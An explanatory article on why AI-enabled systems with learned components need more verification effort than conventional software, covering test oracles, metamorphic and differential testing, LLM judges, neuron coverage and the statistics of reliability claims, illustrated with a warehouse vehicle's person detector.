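# Why AI-enabled systems need more verification effort than conventional software

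## What verification does, and what a learned component changes

An AI-enabled system is a software system with at least one learned component, which is a model whose behaviour comes from data. Engineers collect examples and run a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers (the weights) until the model's outputs match the examples well enough. They then build the model, often an image detector or a language model, into a larger program. That program usually also contains plenty of conventional software, in which programmers write out the behaviour as explicit instructions. In *What is Really Different in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems?*, a talk for the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, Ozkaya (2021) defines an AI-enabled system as one with AI components that a team must develop, deploy and sustain along with all the other software and hardware.

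A system needs checking before others rely on it, and engineers divide this work into verification and validation. Verification checks that the system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that it does what its users and surroundings need. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes the difference as one between building the system correctly (verification) and building the right system (validation).

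Engineers at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) and elsewhere argue that AI-enabled systems need more verification and validation than conventional software, for three reasons. The learned component is uncertain. Data, models and software depend on each other so closely that a change to one can disrupt the others. The system is also more vulnerable to attackers and to changes in its surroundings.

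### Where the argument comes from

An early statement is a short guide for decision makers at the US Department of Defense. Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya, in *AI Engineering* (2019), start from the position that an AI system is still a software-intensive system and that the established principles of software engineering apply to it. They then name four concerns that are "exaggerated" once machine learning comes in:

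- Teams have to design for uncertainty in components, data, models and output.
- They have to manage parts that change at different speeds, since data and models may change often while the rest of the system stands still.
- Data needs more resources, at the start and for as long as the system runs.
- Verifying, validating and securing the system has to allow for ambiguity and for a larger attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can influence the system.

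The guide draws on its authors' experience in software engineering, cybersecurity and applied AI. It contains no measurements of effort.

Ozkaya took the argument further in a 2020 *IEEE Software* article with the same title as her later talk. Staron, in *Engineering AI systems*, quotes its thesis that AI systems differ in "the quality attributes for which we need to design and analyze", and not necessarily in the design techniques. A quality attribute is a property of a whole system, such as security or ease of modification, rather than of a particular function. In the 2021 talk Ozkaya lists six that matter for machine learning: monitorability, security, privacy, data centricity, explainability and sustainability. Monitorability, for example, adds work because a learned component may degrade at a different rate from the rest of the system. The team has to build extra components to detect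 the decline, and presumably has to verify those too. According to Staron, the 2020 article also discusses misconceptions about engineering AI systems, including the belief that engineers can fully specify a system or fully verify its correctness, which they can't do for conventional software either.

In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk management framework. Its Appendix B lists risks that are "new or increased" compared with traditional software, and several of them affect testing. The ground truth, meaning the correct answers to test against, may not exist or may not be available. Changes during training, intentional or not, may fundamentally alter how a system performs. Training data may become outdated, and systems may need more frequent maintenance because of drift. Testing standards are underdeveloped,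 and engineers struggle to decide what to test.

NIST is revising the framework but does not seem to have published a new version. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carried a notice of the revision in June 2026, as did the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) in August. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That might affect the entry in Appendix B on the environmental impact of computing, and perhaps the one on harmful bias, but not the entries on testing, which don't concern those subjects.

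These statements are not fully independent, since Ozkaya contributed to two of the three. They are expert judgement, and the wording in each ("exaggerated", "new or increased") is compatible with a difference of degree. *Specifications* (2024), a paper on engineering with language models, similarly argues that most specifications are somewhat ambiguous and ordinary software is hard to test for every behaviour, but that language models are more ambiguous still. Whether that amounts to a difference in kind is disputed.

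### A vehicle in a warehouse

The example here is a driverless vehicle that carries pallets through a warehouse, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A camera takes pictures of the aisle ahead. A learned detector draws a box around every person in each picture and gives each box a score. A tracker links the boxes from one picture to the next and works out how far away each person is. A braking rule applies the brakes if anyone is closer than a threshold distance. The tracker and the braking rule are ordinary code. The vehicle has the layout that the National Academies describe as typical of autonomous machines, in which sensors feed decision and control logic, which drives actuators.

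The threshold depends on the vehicle's speed *v*, in metres per second:

threshold = 0.5*v* + *v*²/4 + 1 metres

The first term is the distance the vehicle covers in the half second between the picture and the brakes taking hold. The second is the braking distance at a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The last is a margin of one metre. At the top speed of 2 metres per second, the threshold is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 metres.

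The vehicle also has operating conditions: it has to work indoors, with the lights on, on a dry floor, and around adults on foot. Standards call these conditions the operational design domain. The National Academies give the example of a driver assistance system designed for use only on freeways, in daytime and good weather.

Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, separate verification from validation with a notation that they borrow from the software engineer Michael Jackson. Write R for the requirement (the vehicle never strikes a person), E for the facts about the warehouse that hold whatever the vehicle does, S for the specification of the vehicle's behaviour, P for the program and M for the platform it runs on. The sign ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows from the left. Then:

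- verification aims to show P, M ⊢ S
- validation aims to show E, P, M ⊢ R

Suppose a vehicle at top speed needs 2 metres to stop, and a worker steps out from behind a rack 1.5 metres ahead of it. The vehicle hits him even if every line of code meets S, because whoever wrote E assumed that nobody appears that close. Conventional software fails this way too. Lavazza and Morasca give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost because its engineers had an inadequate description of the horizontal speeds it could reach.

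### Verifying the braking rule

Developers rarely prove either statement formally. As Lavazza and Morasca note, developers instead gather evidence by testing and inspection, and for the braking rule that evidence is easy to get and fairly good.

Verification begins with a requirement, for example that the vehicle must apply full braking when a tracked person is at or inside the threshold distance. An engineer then traces the requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Tracing reveals requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

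The tester next runs tests with known answers, working out every expected answer from the formula beforehand. At 2 metres per second, a person at 2.9 metres should trigger the brakes and a person at 3.1 metres should not. At 1 metre per second, the threshold falls to 1.75 metres, which gives another pair of tests, one on either side of it. If a programmer typed *v*²/2 where the formula has *v*²/4, the threshold at top speed would be 4 metres, the vehicle would brake for the person at 3.1 metres, and the test would fail.

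Code coverage then measures how much of the program the tests run. The rule contains one comparison with two outcomes, so two tests cover it completely. Coverage identifies code that no test has run, but full coverage doesn't show that the code is right, and the mistyped formula would get full coverage too. A second programmer also reviews the code, and this rule is short enough for a reviewer to understand all of it.

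The last step saves the most money over the years. If the team later rewrites the software that sends vehicles to the charging station, the evidence for the braking rule is still valid, provided that the two parts share nothing that affects braking. They could share something the team hasn't noticed. Ozkaya counts such hidden dependencies among the problems that conventional systems already have.

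### The same steps on the detector

Everything above still works for the rule when its input comes from a learned detector. A tester can feed it invented distances without using the camera. These tests show that the vehicle brakes for a *tracked* person, but they give no evidence about a person for whom the detector never returned a box.

The first problem in verifying the detector is its requirement. "Find every person" is easy to write down, but nobody knows how to refine it into conditions on pixels. The National Academies make the same point about specifying that an image contains a car. They describe the data as the real specification of a learned component, and say it is always incomplete because no team can collect an example of every possible input.

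Tracing fails next, because no line of code or identifiable group of weights handles crouching people, so an engineer has nothing to link the requirement to. Engineers can still run tests, but no formula supplies the expected answers (testers call this the missing test oracle), so a person has to look at each picture and draw the boxes. Coverage becomes nearly meaningless, because the code of a typical neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions that runs in much the same way for every picture. A single photograph of an empty aisle can exercise almost all of it.

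Review still works for part of a learned component. A colleague can read the training script, check a sample of the labels and ask where the pictures came from, but can learn almost nothing by reading the weights. Some ordinary tests also still work, such as checking that the detector returns its boxes in the right format and on time.

Evidence is hardest to reuse after the team retrains the model, because the old test results are for a model that is no longer in the vehicle. Horneman and colleagues warn that AI systems are acutely sensitive to the dependencies among input data, training data and models, and that a change to any one can affect the others quickly and sometimes subtly.

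A study of automated driving, whose abstract is quoted in *Problems with engineering AI systems*, similarly found that machine learning models lack a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness. The study compared these gaps with SQuaRE, a conventional standard for software quality, and found that the missing requirements specification and the lack of robustness were the most serious.

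Lavazza and Morasca trace all this to a single cause. Engineers train a model because they cannot describe the environment well enough to write the program. They build the model only from recorded data, which is a small part of what the environment could produce, so some failures are to be expected outside that data, and usually a few inside it. Lavazza and Morasca grant that conventional software also fails on some inputs, but they treat those failures as mistakes, because somebody knew in principle what the program should do and got it wrong. For a learned component, they regard failure on some inputs as intrinsic. This contrast seems fair for a braking rule that fits on one line, but on a large conventional system nobody may know everything the program should do either.

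### What counts as effort

Verification effort is everything a team spends on gathering evidence and keeping it current. Besides the familiar work of writing and running tests, a learned component requires labels, computing, expert time and a lot of repetition.

Labeling images adds to the work of verifying a learned component. For object recognition, the National Academies explain, a person has to draw a box around each object in each training image and assign it a class, and a missing or badly placed box can harm the detector's performance. Test images need the same care. If one image takes 30 seconds, 10,000 test images take about 83 hours, and having a second person check each one at the same pace doubles that. The braking rule needs perhaps a dozen expected answers, which an engineer can work out in minutes.

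Horneman and colleagues write that AI systems consume resources throughout their lives, including computing, hardware, storage, bandwidth, expertise and time, and that data work in particular needs tremendous amounts of attention. They also write that teams significantly underestimate the resources "nine out of ten times", but they give no data for that figure, so it is best taken as a rule of thumb. NIST's approach adds to the staff needed. It spreads testing, evaluation, verification and validation over the whole life of a system, from checking the assumptions behind data collection to tracking incidents in operation, and would ideally have one group do the testing and evaluation and another do the verification and validation.

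Running the old 10,000 pictures through a retrained detector takes some computing and little else. Repeating the verification takes more effort when the warehouse itself changes, for example with new racking or a new uniform, because the old pictures no longer represent the place and somebody has to collect and label new ones.

The rule and the detector do very different jobs, which complicates any comparison of effort. Finding people in pictures is harder than comparing two numbers, so part of the extra work comes from the task and would remain however the component was built. A like-for-like comparison would need a conventional person detector of equal quality. If Lavazza and Morasca are right about why engineers resort to training, such a detector will seldom exist.

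### What "probabilistic" means

Engineers often sum up the difference by calling learned components probabilistic. The word can mean at least three things, and testers need to respond to each differently.

One is random sampling of outputs. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can then produce different answers on different runs, so a tester has to ask it several times. Engineers can remove most of this variation by having the software always pick the most probable piece. The person detector does not use random sampling.

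Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the input. A worker at the far end of a dim aisle may appear as a few grey pixels that could equally be a stack of boxes. The National Academies list distance, low light, rain, fog and smoke as causes. More training data does not remove this uncertainty, but a better camera might, as might having the vehicle slow down and move closer before it acts.

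Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little training data or knowledge. The picture may be sharp, but the training set may have included no wheelchair users, or too few for training to give them much weight. Less obviously, a system may rely on an incidental feature of its training data. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. In the warehouse, if every worker in the training pictures wore an orange vest, the detector may respond mainly to orange and miss a visitor in a grey coat. Adding data that covers the missing cases reduces this uncertainty.

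None of this requires the detector to be random. Once training ends, its weights are fixed, and the same picture gives the same boxes every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers, most of which engineers can control. If the detector misses the visitor in the grey coat, it will miss her on every rerun of that picture, so running one test a thousand times gives no more information than running it once.

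The detector is unpredictable in a different sense, in that nobody can say what it will do with a picture they haven't tried. A colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 values, each from 0 to 255, so the number of possible pictures has more than two million digits. The braking rule also accepts far more combinations of speed and distance than anyone could test, but an engineer can use its formula to work out what happens between the tested points. For the detector, the engineer has to assume a kind of smoothness, that a picture between two familiar ones will get a response between theirs. The National Academies caution that some machine learning algorithms have inherent difficulty meeting that assumption.

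An engineer may report that the detector misses one person in a thousand. The randomness behind that figure comes from which pictures the camera happens to take in the warehouse, so the figure holds only for the mix of people, light and clutter that the test pictures represent.

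## Testing without a complete specification

Testers can claim that a detector misses one person in a thousand only if somebody knows which pictures contain a person. People can usually tell at a glance, but nobody has managed to write down how they do it as a rule over pixels.

An engineer might start by defining a person as "a tall, narrow shape with a rounded top". That rule misses a crouching worker and accepts a roll of carpet standing on end. Adding exceptions helps for a while, but pixel values have no simple relation to what is in the picture. Dimming the lights changes nearly all of the 921,600 values without changing the right answer, whereas a distant worker stepping behind a rack changes the right answer but perhaps only a few hundred values.

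Fuyuki Ishikawa, a software engineering researcher at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, thinks the main attraction of machine learning is that learned systems can do "vaguely defined things that cannot be put into words" (interview in NII Today, *New Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, 2018).

### Examples as the specification

Engineers therefore specify the detector by example, with a large set of pictures and the correct boxes for each. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) treats the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. On that view, anything missing from the test data is in effect not required, so a detector that never finds wheelchair users still meets its specification if no test picture shows one.

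The National Academies want designers to specify how much training data each learned component needs and how that data must vary. For the vehicle, that might mean 50,000 pictures of people 1 to 10 metres away, at every light level in the warehouse, standing, crouching and carrying boxes. Designers can estimate the amount from a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the quantity of training data. An engineer can then check the data against the specification by counting pictures, although a correct count doesn't show that the detector works.

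Any such data set has gaps between its examples, and safety in those gaps depends on the detector responding smoothly. If the training data shows a worker at 4 metres and at 6 metres, the detector should draw a box of intermediate size around him at 5 metres.

"Between" is hard to define here. Averaging the two pictures pixel by pixel produces a double exposure with two half-transparent workers, which the camera will never record. The word has to refer to the scene (distance, posture, light). The National Academies use it informally but note that researchers have tried to formalise it. The assumption also doesn't cover inputs outside the range of the examples, such as a wheelchair user when both examples show standing workers.

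### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an output is right. Liem and Panichella (2020) explain in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* that in traditional software it may be an assertion that states the expected output for a given input. The oracle problem is the difficulty of determining whether a test has passed. Conventional software has this problem too, for example when a simulation computes a result nobody knew beforehand. The braking rule doesn't have it because its formula gives the expected output for every input. According to *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021), the oracle in machine learning is the data, which does not always represent the problem correctly.

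Engineers were reporting this difficulty by the summer of 2018, when Ishikawa and Yoshioka collected 278 valid answers to a questionnaire for *How do engineers perceive difficulties in engineering of machine-learning systems?* (2019). According to a summary by Kalinowski and colleagues (2024), respondents found testing and making decisions with customers the most difficult activities, and the causes they chose most often were the imperfection of learned components, the lack of an oracle and uncertain behaviour. The two difficulties probably share a cause, since Ishikawa says in the interview that nobody can determine a system's accuracy before it is built, which makes it hard to agree a contract.

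The survey is weak evidence about verification effort. Respondents chose from predefined categories and reported their perceptions rather than hours spent. The organisers recruited through mailing lists and social media, according to a Japanese poster by Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues (2019), *高信頼な機械学習応用システム* ("Highly reliable machine learning systems"). About 34% of respondents worked in research and development and only 2% in quality management or assurance. Safety had been an important quality in their projects for 16.3% of respondents, while 71% said this of outputs that people could accept and understand. The survey also predates the wide use of language models.

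Without a formula for the right answer, testers use several substitutes.

### Human labels

Without a complete specification, testers usually rely on people to label the test data. Labeling 10,000 test pictures takes about 83 hours, and the labelers make mistakes, some of which are hard to find.

Suppose each test picture contains one person. The labelers miss 50 people and the detector misses 20, including 10 whom the labelers also missed. The labelers and the detector then disagree about 50 people, 40 found only by the detector and 10 found only by the labelers. Someone can settle those disagreements by looking at the pictures again. The 10 people whom both missed cause no disagreement, so the team counts only 10 of the detector's 20 misses. Some overlap is likely because a grey figure in a dim corner is hard for both people and detectors to spot. A second labeler reduces the problem but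 may overlook the same figure.

### Metamorphic testing

Testers can sometimes check how two outputs relate without knowing whether either is correct, a technique called metamorphic testing. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates it with the sine function. A tester who doesn't know the value of sin(0.7) can still check that sin(−0.7) equals −sin(0.7).

For the vehicle, the tester takes a picture, darkens it by 30% and runs the detector on both versions. The boxes should stay in almost the same place. *MarMot* (2023), which uses a brightened image as its example, calls the original the source test case and the altered version the follow-up. If *f* is the detector and *T* the darkening, the relation is:

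*f*(*T*(picture)) ≈ *f*(picture)

Nobody has to label anything, so applying ten alterations to each of 10,000 pictures gives 100,000 tests for little more than the cost of computing. *DeepRoad* applies the idea to automated driving, where the steering angle should stay about the same in fine weather and in rain. It creates the rainy pictures with a generative adversarial network, a type of model that can produce realistic images. According to *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024), DeepRoad exposed more inconsistent steering than the earlier tool DeepTest. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) presents a version for object detectors, which pastes an extra object into a real picture and checks that the detections remain consistent with those in the original.

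A model can satisfy the relation and still be wrong, as *MarMot* notes. A detector that never draws a box passes every darkening test, and so does one that misses the visitor in the grey coat in both the original and the darkened picture.

The relation can also be wrong. An engineer has to decide how much darkness it should allow, because past some level nobody could see the person, and a detector that returns no box is behaving reasonably. According to *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving*, relations that fully capture safety-critical behaviour are hard to design when traffic and weather keep changing, but unlike a full specification, they don't have to be complete to be useful.

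### Comparing several models

In differential testing, the tester runs two or more models on the same input and looks for disagreements. If one detector finds a person and the other doesn't, at least one is wrong. *DeepXplore* (2017) automates the search by altering inputs until several networks give different answers.

If two detectors each miss 100 people in the 10,000 pictures, and 60 of those misses are the same, they disagree on 80 pictures, 40 where only the first missed someone and 40 where only the second did. At 30 seconds each, a person can check those 80 in 40 minutes, instead of 83 hours for all 10,000. However, comparing the detectors does not reveal the 60 people they both missed.

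The method works best when the models fail on different pictures, but models trained on the same photographs are likely to fail on the same ones. If every worker in those photographs wore an orange vest, five detectors trained on them may all learn to detect orange rather than workers. Collecting separate data for each model would help, but the team would then pay for data collection and labeling several times.

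### Language models as judges

Language models are also hard to test because many differently worded answers can be right. Suppose the warehouse adds a language model that writes a short explanation whenever a vehicle stops. Nobody can list all the acceptable explanations in advance, and checking thousands of them by hand is slow. Teams therefore often have a second language model grade the answers.

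*Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes early work in which strong LLM judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. It adds that even state-of-the-art judges still deviate systematically from people.

Two measurements from 2026 give an idea of the size of the disagreement. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and a model judge decided whether responses violated given rules, using 90 items in all. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

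kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people, and 0.76 between people. The first figure implies a chance agreement of about 54% and means the judge achieved roughly 71% of the possible agreement beyond chance. On this task, the judge agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with each other after correcting for chance, though 90 items is a small sample.

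For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, annotators marked 300 answers as correct or incorrect using reference answers. The judge model gave the same verdict in 92.67% of cases and a different one in the other 22. Four other judge models also mostly agreed with it, including GPT-5.4, which did so 92.8% of the time. This agreement supports the choice of judge, but the models could share a bias.

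A judge's 7% error rate matters more as the system being tested improves. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 980 are right, and the judge errs equally often on right and wrong answers. It rejects about 69 of the right answers and about 19 of the 20 wrong ones. A person has to sort through these reported failures, roughly four in five of which are the judge's mistakes.

Checking a model judge also takes human work. For *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compared 54 model judges, three annotators assessed each of 1,994 samples, a total of 5,982 assessments. A team that changes its judge or its task would presumably have to repeat some of this work.

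### What coverage measures

An oracle determines whether a single test passed, while coverage is meant to show whether enough different tests have been run. Code coverage can't show that for the detector, because processing almost any picture runs nearly all of the code.

*DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage as a replacement. A neuron is a small unit inside the network that combines numbers from other units and produces an output. The tester picks a threshold and computes:

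neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds the threshold in at least one test / all neurons

Suppose a network has three neurons and the threshold is 0.25. One picture gives outputs of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and another gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0. Together they cover two of the three neurons, or 67%. *DeepXplore* reports coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% for three networks on a standard set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The measure therefore at least distinguishes between cases where code coverage barely does.

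*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares neuron coverage to statement coverage, which measures how many lines of a program the tests have run. The comparison is loose because programmers write each line for a purpose but don't assign purposes to individual neurons. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether covering more neurons finds more faults.

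The results are mostly discouraging. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title, where robustness means a network's resistance to small changes in its input. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined faults directly. Because a network has no faulty lines of code to count, the researchers grouped similar misclassified images and treated each group as one fault. To check the grouping, they retrained two networks on 85% of the images in a group. One network then classified on average 66.64% of that group's remaining images correctly, compared with 27.74% of the images in other groups. This suggests that the groups correspond at least roughly to separate faults.

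The researchers then drew 60 random test sets of each size and compared the number of faults in each set with its neuron coverage. They did the same for geometric diversity, which measures how varied the test images are without using the neurons of the network under test. The table gives the rank correlations, where 100% would mean that a higher score always goes with more faults, and 0% would mean no such tendency.

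| Images per test set | Neuron coverage, small photographs | Diversity, small photographs | Neuron coverage, digits | Diversity, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −22% | 29% | −7% | 34% |
| 200 | 5.3% | 32% | 2% | 26% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 25% | 2% | 33% |
| 400 | 22% | 31% | 29% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 29% | 27% | 35% |

For neuron coverage, only the last two figures for digits are statistically significant. Diversity does better, but its correlation of around 30% is still modest. The networks and images were small, so the exact figures may not carry over to a modern person detector.

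Researchers have also proposed finer measures. One, as defined in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), splits each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, called NLC, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the original tests are still included. NLC's designers proposed counting only tests that raise the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues measured drops of up to 10.42% from reordering alone. NLC also has no maximum, so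 a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

### Scenario coverage

Another approach is to measure how much of the system's operating environment the tests cover. The National Academies describe one such method, scenario-driven development, as promising. Engineers break the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios and check the system's performance in each one. The National Academies note that a device moving goods in a warehouse can have a reasonably predictable environment, which should make its catalogue easier to write than a self-driving car's.

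With four light levels, three distances, four postures and five kinds of clothing, the warehouse catalogue has 240 combinations. How many pictures each combination needs is a statistical question, but at 40 each, the team needs 9,600 pictures and 80 hours of labeling. Adding one more distinction, whether a rack partly hides the person, doubles both figures. The team could test every pair of conditions rather than every combination, which takes at least 20 combinations, but it might then miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a grey coat, a crouching posture and dim light.

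Results for each scenario can reveal weaknesses that an average hides. The poster by Ishikawa and colleagues gives an example, possibly only a schematic one, in which extra training data raises overall accuracy from 78% to 82% while the model's weak areas shift or grow. However, the scenario catalogue contains only what somebody thought to list. A team that leaves out clothing could cover every listed scenario without testing anyone in a grey coat.

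### Passing the tests for the wrong reason

A detector can also pass by relying on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but has nothing to do with it. Suppose the test pictures show 10,000 people, 9,900 in orange vests and 100 visitors without vests, and the detector responds mainly to orange. It misses 10 of the people in vests and 60 of the visitors. It still finds 99.3% of people overall, so it meets a 99% requirement even though it misses most visitors.

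More test pictures of the same kind would give the same result, because the training and test pictures share the coincidence. The National Academies recommend that a separate verification team write its own data requirements and collect its own data. That team might or might not think to photograph visitors.

A more direct check is to change only the suspected cue. The National Academies propose tests that modify the background of an image or randomly alter inputs that shouldn't matter. For the system that used snow to identify bears, a tester can paste the bear onto a picture of grass. If the answer changes to "dog", the system was relying on the snow. In the warehouse, the tester can recolour the vests grey and see whether the detection boxes disappear, or hang an empty vest on a rack and see whether a box appears. These metamorphic tests target a particular suspected cue and need few or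 no new labels.

These tests can give false alarms, since a badly pasted bear may confuse the system for reasons unrelated to snow. Someone must also suspect the cue before testing for it. Explanation tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected an answer, can help testers decide where to look, but the National Academies conclude that both these tools and the design of test data need to improve.

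When a tester finds such a cue, the team can often remove the coincidence from the training data, for instance by recolouring half the vests, but must then retrain and retest the detector. Cues that nobody suspects may stay hidden until the system is in use. The National Academies acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs has a similar limit, because it depends on the training data covering every important kind of variation, which nobody can check before deployment.

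## How many tests a statistical claim needs

Suppose the warehouse team wants to claim that the detector misses at most 1 person in every 1,000 encounters. An encounter occurs each time a person enters the vehicle's path, and the detector passes if it draws a box around that person in time for the vehicle to stop.

If the true miss rate is *p*, the detector passes one encounter with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent encounters in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team wants a detector at the limit to have only a small chance α of getting through, so it sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ = α and takes logarithms:

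*n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. With *p* = 0.001, the formula gives 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995 encounters without a miss. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the required number is about 3/*p*. A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 tests. For *p* = 0.001, 99% confidence requires 4,603.

A confidence level of 95% means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. That probability would also depend on what the team had reason to believe before testing.

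A detector also has to be far better than the limit to pass the test reliably. One that misses 1 person in 3,000 meets the requirement comfortably, but has only a 37% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a miss. For a 95% chance, it needs a miss rate of about 1 in 58,000.

### What the count assumes

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same mix of encounters as real use, and that the miss rate stays fixed. Retraining can change the miss rate, so the count of tests must then restart from zero.

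A statistical claim about a detector's miss rate assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases it will meet in use, but real test sets often aren't. Testers like to collect hard cases because they expose faults, but the miss rate on those cases doesn't estimate the miss rate in use. A set of easy cases is worse, since it makes the detector look better than it is. The claim also doesn't cover attackers, who look for the failures that random sampling rarely finds.

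Even a perfectly representative sample supports only a claim about average performance. A detector can meet a limit on its overall miss rate while missing everyone in a small group, such as wheelchair users, if they make up only 1 encounter in 2,000.

### Twenty conditions, and one miss

To rule that out, the team might divide the operating conditions into 20 groups and make the same claim for each. At 2,995 tests per group, this takes 59,900 tests, and each claim has its own 5% chance of error. If the detector were exactly at the limit in all 20 groups, it would have a 64% chance of passing in at least one.

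For 95% confidence in all 20 claims together, the team can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, giving each an α of 0.0025. The formula then gives 5,989 tests per condition, or 119,780 in all. At 30 seconds per encounter, checking them takes about 1,000 hours, compared with 25 hours for the single claim.

The larger figure applies if the team clears conditions separately, for example by allowing the vehicle into bright aisles while still testing dim ones. If the vehicle isn't released until all 20 conditions have passed, 59,900 tests are enough, because a single miss in any condition blocks the release and a condition over the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

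Finding the encounters may be harder than checking them. If a wheelchair user comes into a vehicle's path once a day, collecting 5,989 such encounters takes more than 16 years. The team would have to stage most of them and argue that staged encounters resemble real ones.

So far the detector has never missed. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, also give the formula for tests that include failures. If the team allows one miss, it needs the smallest *n* for which

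(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α

The first term is the chance of no misses, and the second is the chance of exactly one. With the same limit and confidence, one miss raises *n* from 2,995 to 4,742, and two misses raise it to about 6,300.

Before testing starts, the team has to decide how many misses to allow. If it plans for 2,995 tests with no misses, but extends the run to 4,742 after seeing one, a detector whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit can pass either with no misses in the first 2,995 tests or with one miss in all 4,742. This raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

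### The limits on ultra-high reliability

One miss in 1,000 is a modest requirement. Aircraft controls and nuclear protection systems have to be far more reliable, and two 1993 papers on conventional software showed that testing can't confirm reliability at that level.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be 1 in a billion. Its average time to failure is then about 10 billion hours. A tester who runs one copy until it fails should expect to wait more than 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

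Reliability growth models predict a program's reliability by extrapolating from its improvement as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level once programmers had removed 23 bugs. By then the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

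Testing faster than real time helps only when a system receives inputs infrequently. A program that receives one input a day, and that a tester can run in a tenth of a second, needs about 1.3 years of testing to reach the same level. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time. Butler and Finelli add that someone must also check each answer, which often takes longer than running the program.

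Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same limit from the other direction. Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing and the observer has no other information about it. On their assumptions, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. For even odds of another billion hours without failure, testers must therefore have already observed a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

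They also ask whether a good development process could fill the gap. If a process has produced *n* successful products in *n* attempts, their formula for the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. They regard even this as optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

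Very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mention the telephone switches of the US Bell system, which reportedly kept downtime below three minutes a year until a large outage in 1990. Strigini (2025) cites scheduled air transport as remarkably safe in practice. Such reliability is difficult to show before a system enters service.

### Driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

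That is the minimum. If the cars have the same death rate as human drivers, estimating it to within 20% means observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years to drive. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough for claims about them.

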